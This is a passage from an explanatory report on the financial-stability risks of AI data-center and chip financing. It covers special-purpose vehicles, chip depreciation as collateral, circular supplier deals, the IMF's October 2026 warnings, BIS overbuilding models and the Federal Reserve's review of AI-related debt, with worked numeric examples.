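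The lenders' losses also depend on the size of the guarantee. If the tenant had guaranteed a value of only $6 billion, it would pay $1 billion after a sale at $5 billion, and the lenders would lose $2 billion.

The parts of this protection are likely to fail together. A hyperscaler is most likely to leave when demand for computing is weak, which is also when few other companies want a data center. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own many of their data centers outright, so if demand fell they might move work into those and let the leases lapse. Several might do so at once, and a company that could easily pay on one guarantee might then owe on a dozen while its own revenue was falling, which bankers call wrong-way risk.

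OpenAI and Anthropic use much of the computing power, but in March neither had a public credit rating or could have supported borrowing on this scale itself. They rent capacity from hyperscalers, which owe rent to the SPVs. If an AI developer stopped paying, the hyperscaler would still owe its rent, so the hyperscaler's shareholders would absorb the first loss. That is reassuring when the hyperscaler is Microsoft, but less so when it is Oracle, which has a lower credit rating and depends on OpenAI.

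A data center may earn no rent before it opens. If chips arrive late or the grid connection is delayed, a project can owe interest while having less capacity to rent out than its lenders expected. Hyperion's lenders provided their money more than three years before the first lease was due to begin.

### Why chips make poor collateral

Collateral is property that a lender can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. It protects the lender only if its value stays above what the borrower still owes. Land and power lines hold their value for decades, but AI chips lose theirs much faster because each new generation does more work for the same electricity, and customers then pay less for older chips.

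As another illustration, suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with a $70 million loan and repays $14 million of it each year.

| End of year | Still owed | Chips' value if it falls 30% a year | Chips' value if it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $42 million | $49 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $28 million | $34 million | $13 million |
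| 4 | $14 million | $24 million | $6 million |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, they are always worth enough to cover the loan. At 50%, they are worth less than the debt from the first year, and if the borrower defaults after two years, the lender recovers $25 million of the $42 million it is owed. Nobody knows in advance which rate will apply, because it depends on chips that don't exist yet. A lender that has to sell will probably be selling at the same time as others, into a market with too many used chips.

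Lenders are nonetheless starting to accept chips as security. Van Nieuwerburgh compares these loans with aircraft leasing, where investors have long financed expensive equipment against the income it earns. He considers the comparison imperfect because chips have a shorter economic life and their value depends on how AI models are designed. A lender to a chip owner relies mostly on the customer's contract to use the chips, so their resale value hardly matters if the contract runs longer than the loan and the customer is financially sound.

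Hyperscalers buy much of their computing equipment with their own money and use outside debt mainly for buildings and power. If the chips age faster than expected, their shareholders lose first. Losses would reach lenders sooner at neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which have borrowed against their chips.

The buildings can become outdated too. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current rack of Nvidia's chips draws about 142 and often needs liquid cooling. Many older data centers can't take such racks without extensive rebuilding. Those now being built, with debts that run into the 2040s, could face the same problem. The grid connection may hold its value best. A new one can take years to get, so a site that already has power is worth something even if its halls are out of date. A shortage of power or chips could raise the value of finished data centers by keeping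 competitors from opening new ones.

### Who holds the debt

The hyperscalers' own bonds have mostly gone to the investors who usually buy safe corporate debt. Quartz names pension funds, insurers that sell annuities, and foreign institutions, especially in Asia. Both the bonds and the long-dated debt of SPVs suit these buyers, who want steady income for many years.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected how investors would finance the $2.9 trillion needed through 2028, with private credit as the largest lender. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft breaks the projected debt down into about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, which packages claims on many loans or leases and sells them to investors. These forecasts of future lending are a poor guide to how much each group holds today. The corporate bond figure already looks far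 too low. The hyperscalers sold half that amount in 2025 alone, and the bank's later forecast for 2026 was twice the four-year total, though it covers more borrowers. Public bond investors have evidently taken on a larger share than Morgan Stanley expected.

In January, *Financing the AI boom*, by BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), described a shift from operating cash flow to debt, with a growing role for private credit, and judged the risks moderate. *Building AI on credit: structures and spillovers* (Eren, 2026), published on October 27 as BIS Bulletin 140, reports that long-term debt and "complex off-balance sheet arrangements" are financing a rising share of AI investment.

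An earlier BIS note calls the obligations in such deals "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but sit largely outside the company's balance sheet. The hyperscaler may commit to buying a set amount of capacity instead of signing a lease, as Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) explains. Private credit funds and other institutions hold the debt. Banks also lend to the vehicles through funding lines, which are agreements to provide cash on request.

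The note lists several ways trouble in such a vehicle could spread to other firms. The vehicle may need to replace a loan when credit is expensive or unavailable. Hyperion avoided this problem with bonds that last as long as its leases, but a project with a five-year loan and a twenty-year building has the maturity mismatch that sank Continental Illinois. Private credit funds may also lend less just as the industry weakens, which would leave half-built projects short of money and push them to borrow from their banks. Finally, hyperscalers may have to pay on the guarantees they gave as tenants, which would turn an invisible obligation into a cash bill.

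Banks are therefore more exposed than one would guess from a list of bondholders. Some also make construction loans that they intend to sell. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early work by Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader, who argue that lenders are beginning to make data-center mortgages to sell to investors. A lender that won't keep a loan has less reason to check it carefully, and loans made to be sold caused much of the damage in the American housing market before 2008. Data-center securitization is still small. Morgan Stanley expected a little more than $30 billion of it in 2026, less than a tenth of its forecast for hyperscaler and related bonds.

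Nobody has published a full account of who would bear which losses. The tenant's accounts show part of a deal, the SPV's show another part, and a pension fund may hold its share through a private credit fund that reports little. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that it was "becoming difficult to track where the risks are being distributed", and that they were "coming to a pension fund near you". International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) describes creditors' demands for clarity about the web of companies, banks, insurers and funds behind the spending.

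Van Nieuwerburgh measured how closely the shares of listed data-center landlords follow the stock market. Their beta rose from roughly 0.5 to around 1 in recent years, which means that the shares used to move about half as much as the market and now tend to move by about the same amount. An insurer that bought data centers for steady rent, expecting them to hold their value when shares fell, now has less of that protection. This evidence is indirect, because the measure covers shares that trade every day, and the private loans may behave differently.

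Even so, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in the March draft that it "would be premature to conclude" that AI infrastructure poses systemic risk like that of past credit booms. Demand for computing was strong, the main tenants had excellent credit, and high use of the data centers could sustain rents for years. He wanted researchers to work out what conditions could make the risk systemic, and regulators to demand better disclosure of leases and guarantees.

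That caution still seems right for debts backed by Meta or Microsoft, whose profits are far larger than any single guarantee. It is harder to apply to neoclouds and to projects whose tenants depend on one AI developer. Van Nieuwerburgh himself said in September that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply", as in every real estate cycle, "and then the prices will collapse". If he is right, data center owners will lose heavily regardless of the contracts, and lenders' losses will depend on how many tenants can still pay.

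## What did the IMF warn of?

The IMF published its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) in Bangkok on October 13, the day before CoreWeave's shares plunged. The first chapter is titled "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities". Markets had held up well through a war in the Middle East and a jump in energy prices, partly because AI companies were investing heavily and earning well. The IMF's economists thought the calm hid weaknesses that could make the next shock worse.

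The IMF named three shocks that could sharply tighten credit in the near term: an AI-driven market correction, a steep rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. It chose them for their likelihood and the harm they could do to markets, according to 后 (2026), *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, a detailed account for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

The IMF warned that the three shocks could become systemic "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities", but that none of them necessarily threatens financial stability by itself. The quotation appears in *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which is otherwise hostile to the IMF. The IMF uses "systemic" in much the same sense as the 2009 definition. Some headlines left out the condition, including Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global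 financial contagion, IMF report warns*. AI shares could fall a long way without causing a systemic shock, and most of the IMF's argument concerns the weaknesses that would also have to be present.

### What could start a correction

The companies at the center of the AI boom have made good profits so far, and the IMF accepts that these help to justify their share prices. But it is concerned that investment and profits could weaken, or not last as long as investors expect. Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*, which summarizes a Reuters report, mentions growing evidence that AI development may need less capital than people had assumed, and the possibility that the economic benefits will disappoint.

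Those two possibilities are very different for the technology but similar for lenders. If engineers find a much cheaper way to train and run AI models, AI may spread faster than anyone planned, while the owner of a half-empty data center still owes interest on its debt. So even if AI succeeds, the people who financed the data centers may not be repaid.

The IMF thought court rulings on AI development could also unsettle markets. Two days later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, added two more possible triggers, AI developers' revenue falling far short of expectations and alarming incidents involving the most advanced models.

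A rise in government bond yields could also start an AI correction, so the first two risks on the IMF's list may occur together. Investors value a company by its expected profits, and they discount distant profits more when interest rates are high. If they require a return of 8% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $46 today. At 9%, it is worth about $42, a drop of nearly 9%. The same change lowers the value of $100 due in two years by less than 2%. Many AI investments are expected to earn most of their profits years from now, so their value is especially sensitive to yields.

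AI companies, in turn, now sell so many bonds that they may compete with governments for investors' money, which would push government yields up further.

Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF department that produces the report, told Yicai at the press briefing how a correction might spread. At first, he said, only technology shares might fall, because shares outside AI had performed unevenly in 2026 and had less far to fall. But the economy's strength depended heavily on AI investment and on spending by people whose AI shares had risen. A correction would reduce both, and the weaker economy would then lower the prices of other assets. Investors had also been unusually willing to take risks, so they might suddenly demand higher credit spreads from all borrowers.

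The last of those steps would make the episode systemic, because higher spreads would then reach borrowers with no connection to AI. Vamvakidis said the severity would depend on the details. In one of the IMF's October scenarios, world GDP is up to 0.4% lower by 2028. In another, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng, it is 1.1% lower.

The IMF expects Asia's developed stock markets to suffer most if AI shares fall, because their shares move most closely with AI shares worldwide. The sell-off in South Korea and Japan later that week fits this expectation. Shares in the euro area, the United Kingdom and most emerging markets follow AI shares less closely, but investors there could still lose heavily because many bought large amounts of American AI stock between 2022 and 2026.

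### Borrowing and crowded positions

The IMF is concerned about the debts of three groups. The hyperscalers are the safest, though they increasingly depend on borrowing. Neoclouds and other smaller AI firms have more debt and lower profits, and the IMF sees them as possible weak links. The third group is investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares.

For investors, the IMF adds hedge funds' gross equity positions to margin loans, which are loans secured on shares. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, puts the total at about 15% of the advanced economies' GDP and says it has grown since 2024. This is much more than investors have borrowed to buy AI stocks, because a gross position counts the full value of a fund's shares, including those bought with its own money, and adds bets on falling prices to bets on rising ones. The total also includes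 companies outside AI. The growth is more worrying than the level, because funds with larger positions have more to sell when their lenders ask for cash, as Situational Awareness did in July.

Pension funds and insurers usually borrow much less, but many have moved money into assets that are hard to sell. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that these institutions also rely increasingly on the same few asset managers. If those managers all reduce risk in the same week, institutions that look independent will sell the same assets at the same time.

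Private credit funds have a different weakness, because some have promised to lend to companies on demand, much as a bank offers an overdraft. In good times few borrowers use the full amount. When credit tightens, many may ask for it at once, and the fund must find the cash, perhaps by refusing new loans to other companies. A software firm or a manufacturer could then lose access to credit because of losses on data centers. Of the weaknesses the IMF describes, this is perhaps the clearest way an AI slump could lead to a systemic event.

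The IMF thinks households are unlikely to be a source of systemic trouble, because their debts have become less burdensome in recent years and their wealth has grown. In 2008, by contrast, American mortgages were at the center of the crisis. Falling share prices could still lead households to spend less.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer commits to buy from the supplier. A cloud company might buy shares in an AI developer, which then signs a long contract to rent the cloud company's computers. Some of the supplier's money then comes back to it as revenue. A chipmaker can do the same with a company that buys its chips.

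The IMF reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals of this kind since 2023. Investors, led by the hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms and secured commitments worth $1.4 trillion in future revenue in exchange. The deals also involved $650 billion of debt, of which the firms that received the investment owe about $320 billion. A handful of these firms account for most of the money and commitments.

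Each dollar of equity and debt therefore came with about $1.47 of promised purchases. Even if the recipients spent all the financing on those purchases, they would need another $450 billion from paying customers or new investors, and they would also have debts to repay. The deals allow data centers to be built sooner, but the recipients still need people and businesses to pay for AI.

Such a deal is not necessarily improper. A supplier may understand a young customer's prospects better than a bank does, and manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy their products. If the customer succeeds, the supplier earns money on both the sale and the investment. But the supplier's sales and investments now depend on the same customer. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk, because the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired".

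In an invented example, a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI developer and lends it another $10 billion. The developer agrees to rent $6 billion of computing power a year for five years. A year later, the developer's revenue falls far short of its plan, so it renegotiates the contract and halves its purchases. Investors now value the developer at $40 billion instead of $100 billion and expect lenders to recover only 60% of their money.

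| What the cloud company has | Before the shortfall | After the shortfall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to the developer | $6 billion a year | $3 billion a year | $3 billion a year |
| Its tenth of the developer's shares | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Its loan to the developer | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |

Unlike an ordinary supplier, which would have lost only the sales, this one has also lost $10 billion on its investments. It will lose $12 billion of revenue over the remaining four years of the contract, and if it borrowed to build the data center, it still has to repay the loan. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called the combination a "triple whammy" at the press briefing.

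Wrong-way risk makes the worst outcome much more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose the sales, shares and loan each have a 20% chance of going bad in a given year. If they depended on three unrelated companies, the chance of losing on all three at once would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three depend on one developer and go bad together, the chance is 20%, or 25 times as high. A supplier that treats them as separate risks will keep far too little money in reserve.

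The damage could be smaller if the developer lost its users to a rival, because the cloud company may be able to rent the spare computing power to that rival. But if demand for AI has fallen everywhere, other developers will be cutting back too. The cloud company will also have less money to invest in them, and they may have been counting on its next investment to pay for their own orders.

How much this matters depends on the supplier. A company with Microsoft's profits could write off a $10 billion investment. Oracle would find the loss of its largest customer much harder to absorb, whether or not it had invested in that customer. The recipient firms' $320 billion of debt is the part most likely to cause trouble for outside lenders, because those firms have the least income. The IMF's total combines deals with very strong and much weaker suppliers, so it isn't enough to judge how serious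 the problem is.

### How the banks would cope

A stress test calculates how banks would fare in a bad year. Economists assume a set of shocks, estimate each bank's losses, and compare the capital left with the minimum regulators require. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The IMF's stress test in October combined an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led market correction. Banks as a whole came through with enough capital, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended below the regulatory limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. The IMF called these "pockets of weakness". Nick Beams of the World Socialist Web Site remarked that some of the pockets seem to be rather large.

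A bank that falls below the limit can still be solvent. Suppose a bank has made $1,000 of loans, has $100 of capital and must keep capital worth at least 7% of its loans. If it loses $40 on those loans, it has $960 of loans and $60 of capital left, or 6.25%, which breaks the rule. It can fix the problem by raising about $7 of new capital or by reducing its loans by about $103. In a panic, few investors want to buy bank shares, so many banks would choose to lend less, which can cut off credit even to healthy companies.

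The result is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the test combined several shocks. High bond yields alone can cost banks a lot by lowering the value of the bonds they hold, so the 22% is not an estimate of how many banks would fall short after an AI crash at a time of stable prices and lower interest rates. The rise from 18% is also hard to interpret, because banks may have become weaker or the IMF may have assumed a harsher set of events than the year before.

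The test may also miss some losses that would reach banks through other lenders, for example if a bank has lent to a fund that has lent to a data center. In the United States, bank loans to nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds and private credit funds, grew by 18% in 2026, and exposures to private equity and private credit grew by 30%. The IMF judged that these exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own" but could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

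### Why governments may have little room to respond

Governments usually fight a slump by spending more or cutting taxes, and central banks by lowering interest rates. But in October 2026, governments had high debts and were paying more to borrow. Energy prices had pushed inflation back up, and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates. Vamvakidis told reporters that markets shouldn't count on economic policy to rescue them again. He saw little room for government spending, and he expected central banks to stay focused on inflation unless the shock itself pushed prices down.

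That exception could be important because a collapse in AI investment would lower inflation. It would reduce demand for chips, electrical equipment and construction workers, and poorer shareholders would spend less. Central banks might then have more freedom to cut rates than they had before the crash. Bond investors seemed to be reasoning this way in mid-October, when Treasury yields fell despite reports of high inflation. But if the crash came during another rise in energy prices, central banks would face a weak economy and high inflation together, which is close to the combination in the stress test.

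Central banks can also lend directly to banks that are short of cash without lowering interest rates. The Federal Reserve did this in March 2023 while it was still raising rates. The IMF's point about limited room therefore applies more to supporting the whole economy through a slump than to stopping a run on the banks.

Because a rescue might be difficult, the IMF wants governments to act beforehand. Vamvakidis and Wu ask them to put public debt on a sustainable path, limit borrowing and liquidity mismatches in AI and private credit, and strengthen defenses against cyberattacks. A liquidity mismatch arises when investors or borrowers can demand cash from a fund faster than it can sell its assets. The IMF also wants regulators to curb investors' borrowing through margin loans and derivatives, which are contracts that let them bet on far more shares than they could afford to buy.

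The IMF suggests capital and concentration requirements for banks' lending to particular sectors. A capital requirement might make a bank hold $10 of its shareholders' money against a $100 data-center loan instead of $7. A concentration requirement would limit the bank's total lending to the sector. Both would make banks safer, but they could also push more lending toward private credit funds, where regulators see less. To account for this, the IMF includes banks' exposures to those funds in its proposal. The rules would work only if regulators could trace who has lent to whom, which Van Nieuwerburgh has found difficult even with published contracts.

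Tougher rules are also hard to time. Lenders were already turning away from CoreWeave that week, and introducing the rules then might have cut off the weakest firms from credit sooner. But if regulators wait for calmer markets, the debt may keep growing.

Georgieva also wants more kinds of investors to help finance AI. A loss of $100 billion does less harm when a thousand well-funded investors share it than when five indebted companies bear it. But spreading the risk makes it harder to track, and in 2008 lenders stopped trusting one another partly because nobody knew who held the bad mortgages. Her proposal would help most if the new investors used little borrowed money and knew what they were buying.

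### How the IMF's view hardened

In April 2026 the IMF's main concern about AI was that continued war in the Middle East might slow AI investment and hurt companies that relied on circular financing. It wrote that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October the IMF counted an AI correction among its three leading risks, and it thought events within the industry could trigger one. The growth of AI debt probably explains much of the change.

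The world economy had also come to depend more visibly on the AI boom. On the day the stability report appeared, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points to 3.1% (耿 and 刘, 2026, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, Xinhua). AI investment improved the forecast by helping to offset the damage from the war, but this also meant that a sudden stop in that investment could do more harm.

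In her article of October 15, Georgieva went further than the report's conditional warning in describing the worst case. She wrote that in a severe scenario, a correction could cascade through a "highly leveraged and circular AI ecosystem", and "the losses could spread around the world" because so many foreigners own American AI assets. She also suggested that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade.

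On November 16, at a summit in the Philippines, the IMF chief told CNBC that the world economy was standing on one leg and that the leg was AI. She put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). That was close to the October figure, when the equity and debt in the 14 deals came to $950 billion, 68% of it debt.

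Her other remarks in the interview, as ifeng relayed them, were calmer. She thought circular financing was not yet enormous but was growing remarkably fast. She also thought investors had expected more than the technology could deliver, so some correction was necessary. She described the recent market falls as orderly and thought they were unlikely to threaten the world economy, but urged vigilance.

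In an interview published on November 26, Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF adviser, discussed AI alongside strained government finances, leverage, geopolitical conflict and the trading of assets as digital tokens, according to Jeffery (2026), in *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*. The IMF did not single out AI, even after the sharp market fall of November 20.

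## What have the BIS and central banks warned of?

In June, before the summer and autumn sell-offs, the BIS was already worried about an AI slump. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* lists the sustainability of AI investment among four pressure points for the world economy, alongside inflation, financial vulnerabilities and weak public finances. The BIS accepts that AI is useful, noting that studies of particular tasks often find time savings of 20% to 50%, although most estimates of economy-wide productivity gains are below one percentage point a year. But it worries that even sensible companies may build far too many data centers.

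### Why competitors may overbuild

The BIS suspects that part of the spending is a race between companies. If they believe that only a few firms with the best technology will dominate the market, each fears losing its place for good if it holds back, so it spends more than it would if it expected to keep its market share anyway.

Economists call this situation a contest. In a textbook version, *n* companies compete for a market that will bring in *V* dollars, and each company's share of the market equals its share of the industry's spending. Each company maximizes its profit by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², if the others reason the same way. In the table, every company expects *V* to be $100 billion.

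| Companies | Total spending | Industry's profit if the market is worth $100 billion | Industry's profit if it is worth only $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
| 5 | $80 billion | $20 billion | A loss of $30 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $10 billion | A loss of $40 billion |

With five companies, each spends $16 billion, wins a fifth of the market and makes a profit of $4 billion. A company that alone cut its spending to $8 billion would see its share fall to a ninth and its profit to about $3.1 billion. If all five cut to $8 billion, each would make $12 billion, but no company gains by cutting first. Each company's spending is therefore sensible, but together it leaves the industry little margin if returns disappoint.

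The BIS's model, by its economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, adds debt and circular financing to a contest of this kind. It calculates the industry's surplus after paying for its investment and debts. In the bad scenario, AI raises productivity by only half as much as expected, some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI developers break up, and companies sell assets in a hurry to repay debt. The surplus is smaller the more the industry has committed to spend, and it turns negative in adverse scenarios. The BIS based the model's numbers on known AI deals and earlier technology booms, so its estimates of any loss could be far off. The model's logic is more robust, because the race only requires companies to believe in a winner-takes-most market.

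Current shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment could make the overbuilding worse. The BIS points out that companies that fear shortages sign long contracts to secure future capacity, and those contracts bind them even if demand disappoints.

AI could also work very well and still disappoint its investors. In one of the BIS's long-run scenarios, automation displaces so many workers that too few customers are left to buy what the machines produce. Growth speeds up for a while, then falls below its old trend because automating more tasks is no longer profitable. This scenario is theoretical, and the BIS does not estimate how likely it is.

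If returns disappoint, the BIS thinks investors could withdraw financing suddenly and turn the boom into a "protracted investment bust". It singles out the engineering and construction contractors that build data centers, many of which have weak balance sheets. A contractor may hire workers and order equipment months before a hyperscaler pays for the job, so widespread cancellations could leave it with debts and no revenue.

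This was a darker view than BIS economists had taken in January, when Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and to financial stability moderate. Even then, they thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations, and they saw a tension because share prices had run far ahead of debt prices. By June, the credit spreads of some AI firms had started to widen while stock investors still expected large gains. The same thing happened again in September.

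### Canals, railways and the dot-com boom

The BIS compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In each case, a real technical breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. Investment eventually fell, and the economy went into recession.

A chart in the report shows how fast investment grew in each boom, as a multiple of its level just before the boom began. The lines measure very different things. The one for canals covers only spending on canal construction and the one for AI covers only the hyperscalers, but the one for British railways covers all investment in Britain, and the one for the 1920s covers all private fixed investment in the United States.

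The BIS chart shows that hyperscalers' spending has grown very quickly, but it can't show whether AI is a bigger boom than the railways were, because a few companies can triple their spending much more easily than a whole country can. If five companies tripled their investment from $150 billion to $450 billion in a country that invests $4 trillion in total, they would raise national investment by only 7.5%. Van Nieuwerburgh's shares of GDP are better for comparing the two booms, though they have comparability problems of their own.

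The BIS also chose booms that ended badly, so its list can't be used to estimate how often booms end that way. Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, names the interstate highways among earlier American buildouts that took a smaller share of national output than AI is on track to take. The highways did not end in a bust of this kind, largely because fuel taxes paid for them, rather than investors expecting a return. That exception fits the BIS's argument fairly well, since AI depends on private investors who do expect a return.

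The four busts did very different amounts of harm, depending heavily on who had borrowed and how strong the banks were. American states borrowed heavily in the 1830s to build canals and set up banks, and eight of them defaulted in the early 1840s. The dot-com bust led to a mild recession. The boom of the 1920s was followed by the Great Depression, but bank failures and bad monetary policy did far more of the damage than overinvestment in electrical equipment. History therefore supports the BIS's warning of an investment slump better than it supports a warning of a financial crisis.

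The British railways may offer the closest parallel in how investors paid. They usually bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest in installments as construction went ahead. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending rose until 1847 because investors had already promised the money. By then many were struggling to pay. A financial crisis followed that year, though a poor harvest and the cost of importing grain also contributed. AI companies have also signed contracts that commit them to spend for years, so construction could continue well after share prices fall. Steady construction in late 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that a slump isn't coming.

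The Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2026 found that data-center investment may soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary for Yicai. But it also found that, at least until 2026, strong cash flow had let the hyperscalers borrow less than telecom companies had for a similar amount of investment.

Another, less comforting difference is that AI chips age much faster than railways and fiber-optic cables did. Those stayed useful for decades, so whoever bought them cheaply after the crash could put them to work. The buyer of a failed AI data center would get much less of what the first investors paid for.

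### Did the BIS warn of another 2008?

The BIS compared an AI bust with 2008, but in more qualified terms than The Next Web reported in August. The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* said the BIS had warned that a bust "could hit credit markets as hard as 2008" because of the amount of debt and circular dealing in the buildout.

Credit spreads, the extra interest lenders charge for risk, tend to rise when share prices fall, especially for riskier companies. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million and owes $60 million. If investors cut their estimate of the assets to $70 million, the cushion protecting its lenders shrinks from $40 million to $10 million, and they will want more interest. Very large moves in the stock and credit markets at once are rare. The BIS gives two precedents, the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the "dash for cash"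 of March 2020, and writes that a new repricing of risk "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" by freezing credit to companies.

Those precedents ended very differently. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors tried to sell almost everything for cash. The Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, and large companies were soon borrowing again. After 2008, credit stayed scarce for much longer because banks had lost so much money. The BIS does not say which outcome an AI bust would resemble, and it does not estimate that AI losses would match those on American mortgages. It names higher interest rates as another possible trigger.

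Still, a general freeze in corporate credit would be a systemic event by the 2009 definition. The BIS was therefore describing a systemic crisis that could happen if a fall in shares spread to credit more widely.

Its evidence that this could happen comes mainly from private credit. Funds that lend directly to companies quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These loans are larger than the funds' other loans but have similar interest rates and lengths, so lenders may not be charging enough for the extra concentration. Software companies often borrow from several funds at once, so a single default can hurt many lenders. Because borrowers disclose little, more than one lender may also be counting on the same collateral.

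Some of these funds were under strain before any AI bust. Small investors had been asking for their money back, and some funds sold assets to pay them even though their contracts did not require it. If the funds stopped lending, the hardest hit would be small and medium-sized companies, which create a large share of new jobs. Banks lend to the funds, so they would share in the losses.

Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, called for urgency in *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the press release accompanying the annual report: "Delay will only make the necessary adjustments more costly." His statement concerns economic policy in general, including inflation and public debt, and does not mention AI, so quoting it as a warning about AI stretches its meaning.

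In its report, the BIS recommends that countries finish implementing Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, and resist calls to loosen bank regulation in the name of simplicity. It also wants stricter rules for lenders that are not banks. One proposal is a minimum haircut, which limits how much an investor can borrow against a security. With a 20% haircut, $100 of bonds can secure a loan of at most $80. A 30% haircut on all its borrowing would have limited a fund like Situational Awareness to borrowing about $2.33 for each dollar of its own, rather than three or four dollars.

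The BIS also asks for detailed reporting of private credit, since authorities "cannot respond to risks they cannot see". This may be the most useful of the proposals, because it would help regulators whether or not AI investment turns out to be excessive. A reporting requirement also would not force funds to sell, as other rules could if introduced during a sell-off.

### The Federal Reserve looks at AI debt

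Federal Reserve officials were raising similar concerns by late 2025. Governor Philip Jefferson said the Fed's surveys showed growing concern about AI, according to Treasury Today. Governor Lisa Cook discussed opaque lending after bankruptcies in the car industry caused unexpected losses at banks, hedge funds and specialist lenders. She expected more such surprises where exposures are large and hard to see, where an industry has grown fast, and where lending arrangements have not yet been through a full credit cycle. The vehicles that finance data centers match all of these conditions, though Cook was not describing data centers in particular.

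In May 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described pressure on asset valuations as elevated. The next edition, published on November 13, the day after Nvidia's shares plunged on Huang's resignation, examined AI in much more detail. Lichtenberg (2026) covered it in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

The Fed found that enthusiasm for AI had helped to push share prices up, while worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans had held them back. Share prices had fallen relative to expected profits over the past year because analysts had raised their profit forecasts, but the ratio was still above its historical median. The extra return investors could expect from shares over safe bonds was close to its lowest on record. Shares this expensive can fall a long way on modest bad news, though they can also stay expensive for years.

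By October 2026, according to 樊, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, over five times the $130 billion issued in 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The IMF's figure of about 10% is lower because it counts only the hyperscalers' bonds. Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing had passed $1.1 trillion. The Fed could not give a firm total for all debt because so much of the rest is private credit.

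The Fed also looked at obligations that do not count as debt. Seven technology companies had about $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, which had grown faster than their borrowing, as Lichtenberg reported. Their balance-sheet debt was a little over $800 billion in the middle of the year. Adding the two numbers would overstate the companies' debt, because a company that has promised to buy chips will receive the chips, and a lease spreads its cost over many years. But the company must pay even if it no longer needs what it ordered, which makes these contracts resemble loans in a slump.

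Chipmakers often guarantee lenders that AI chips will keep a minimum value, so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them. In the earlier example of chips that lose half their value each year, a borrower who defaulted after two years owed $42 million on chips worth $25 million. If the chipmaker had guaranteed a value of $42 million, it would pay the $17 million difference and the lender would lose nothing.

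Each loan is safer because the lender's risk has moved to a company with far larger profits. But the chipmaker takes on wrong-way risk, because used chips are likely to be cheap when it is selling few new ones. Chipmakers and hyperscalers often own shares in the same borrowers. The Fed concluded that these companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest.

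The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to businesses that build and finance AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). These businesses include large technology companies, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. The total is hard to interpret because a loan to Microsoft and a loan to a half-built data center carry very different risks. If a tenth of the total went bad and the banks recovered half of that, they would lose about $50 billion, roughly what JPMorgan Chase earns in a year. The banks could absorb that loss, but a much larger one, or one concentrated at a few banks, would be more dangerous.

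The Fed was fairly reassuring about the rest of the financial system. Banks' capital was close to historic highs, although they still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets. Households' debts were low relative to GDP. Spreads on corporate bonds in general were below their long-run median, and those on junk bonds had risen only slightly, so CoreWeave's troubles had not made borrowing much more expensive for other companies. But low spreads also mean that lenders had charged little for the risk of things getting worse.

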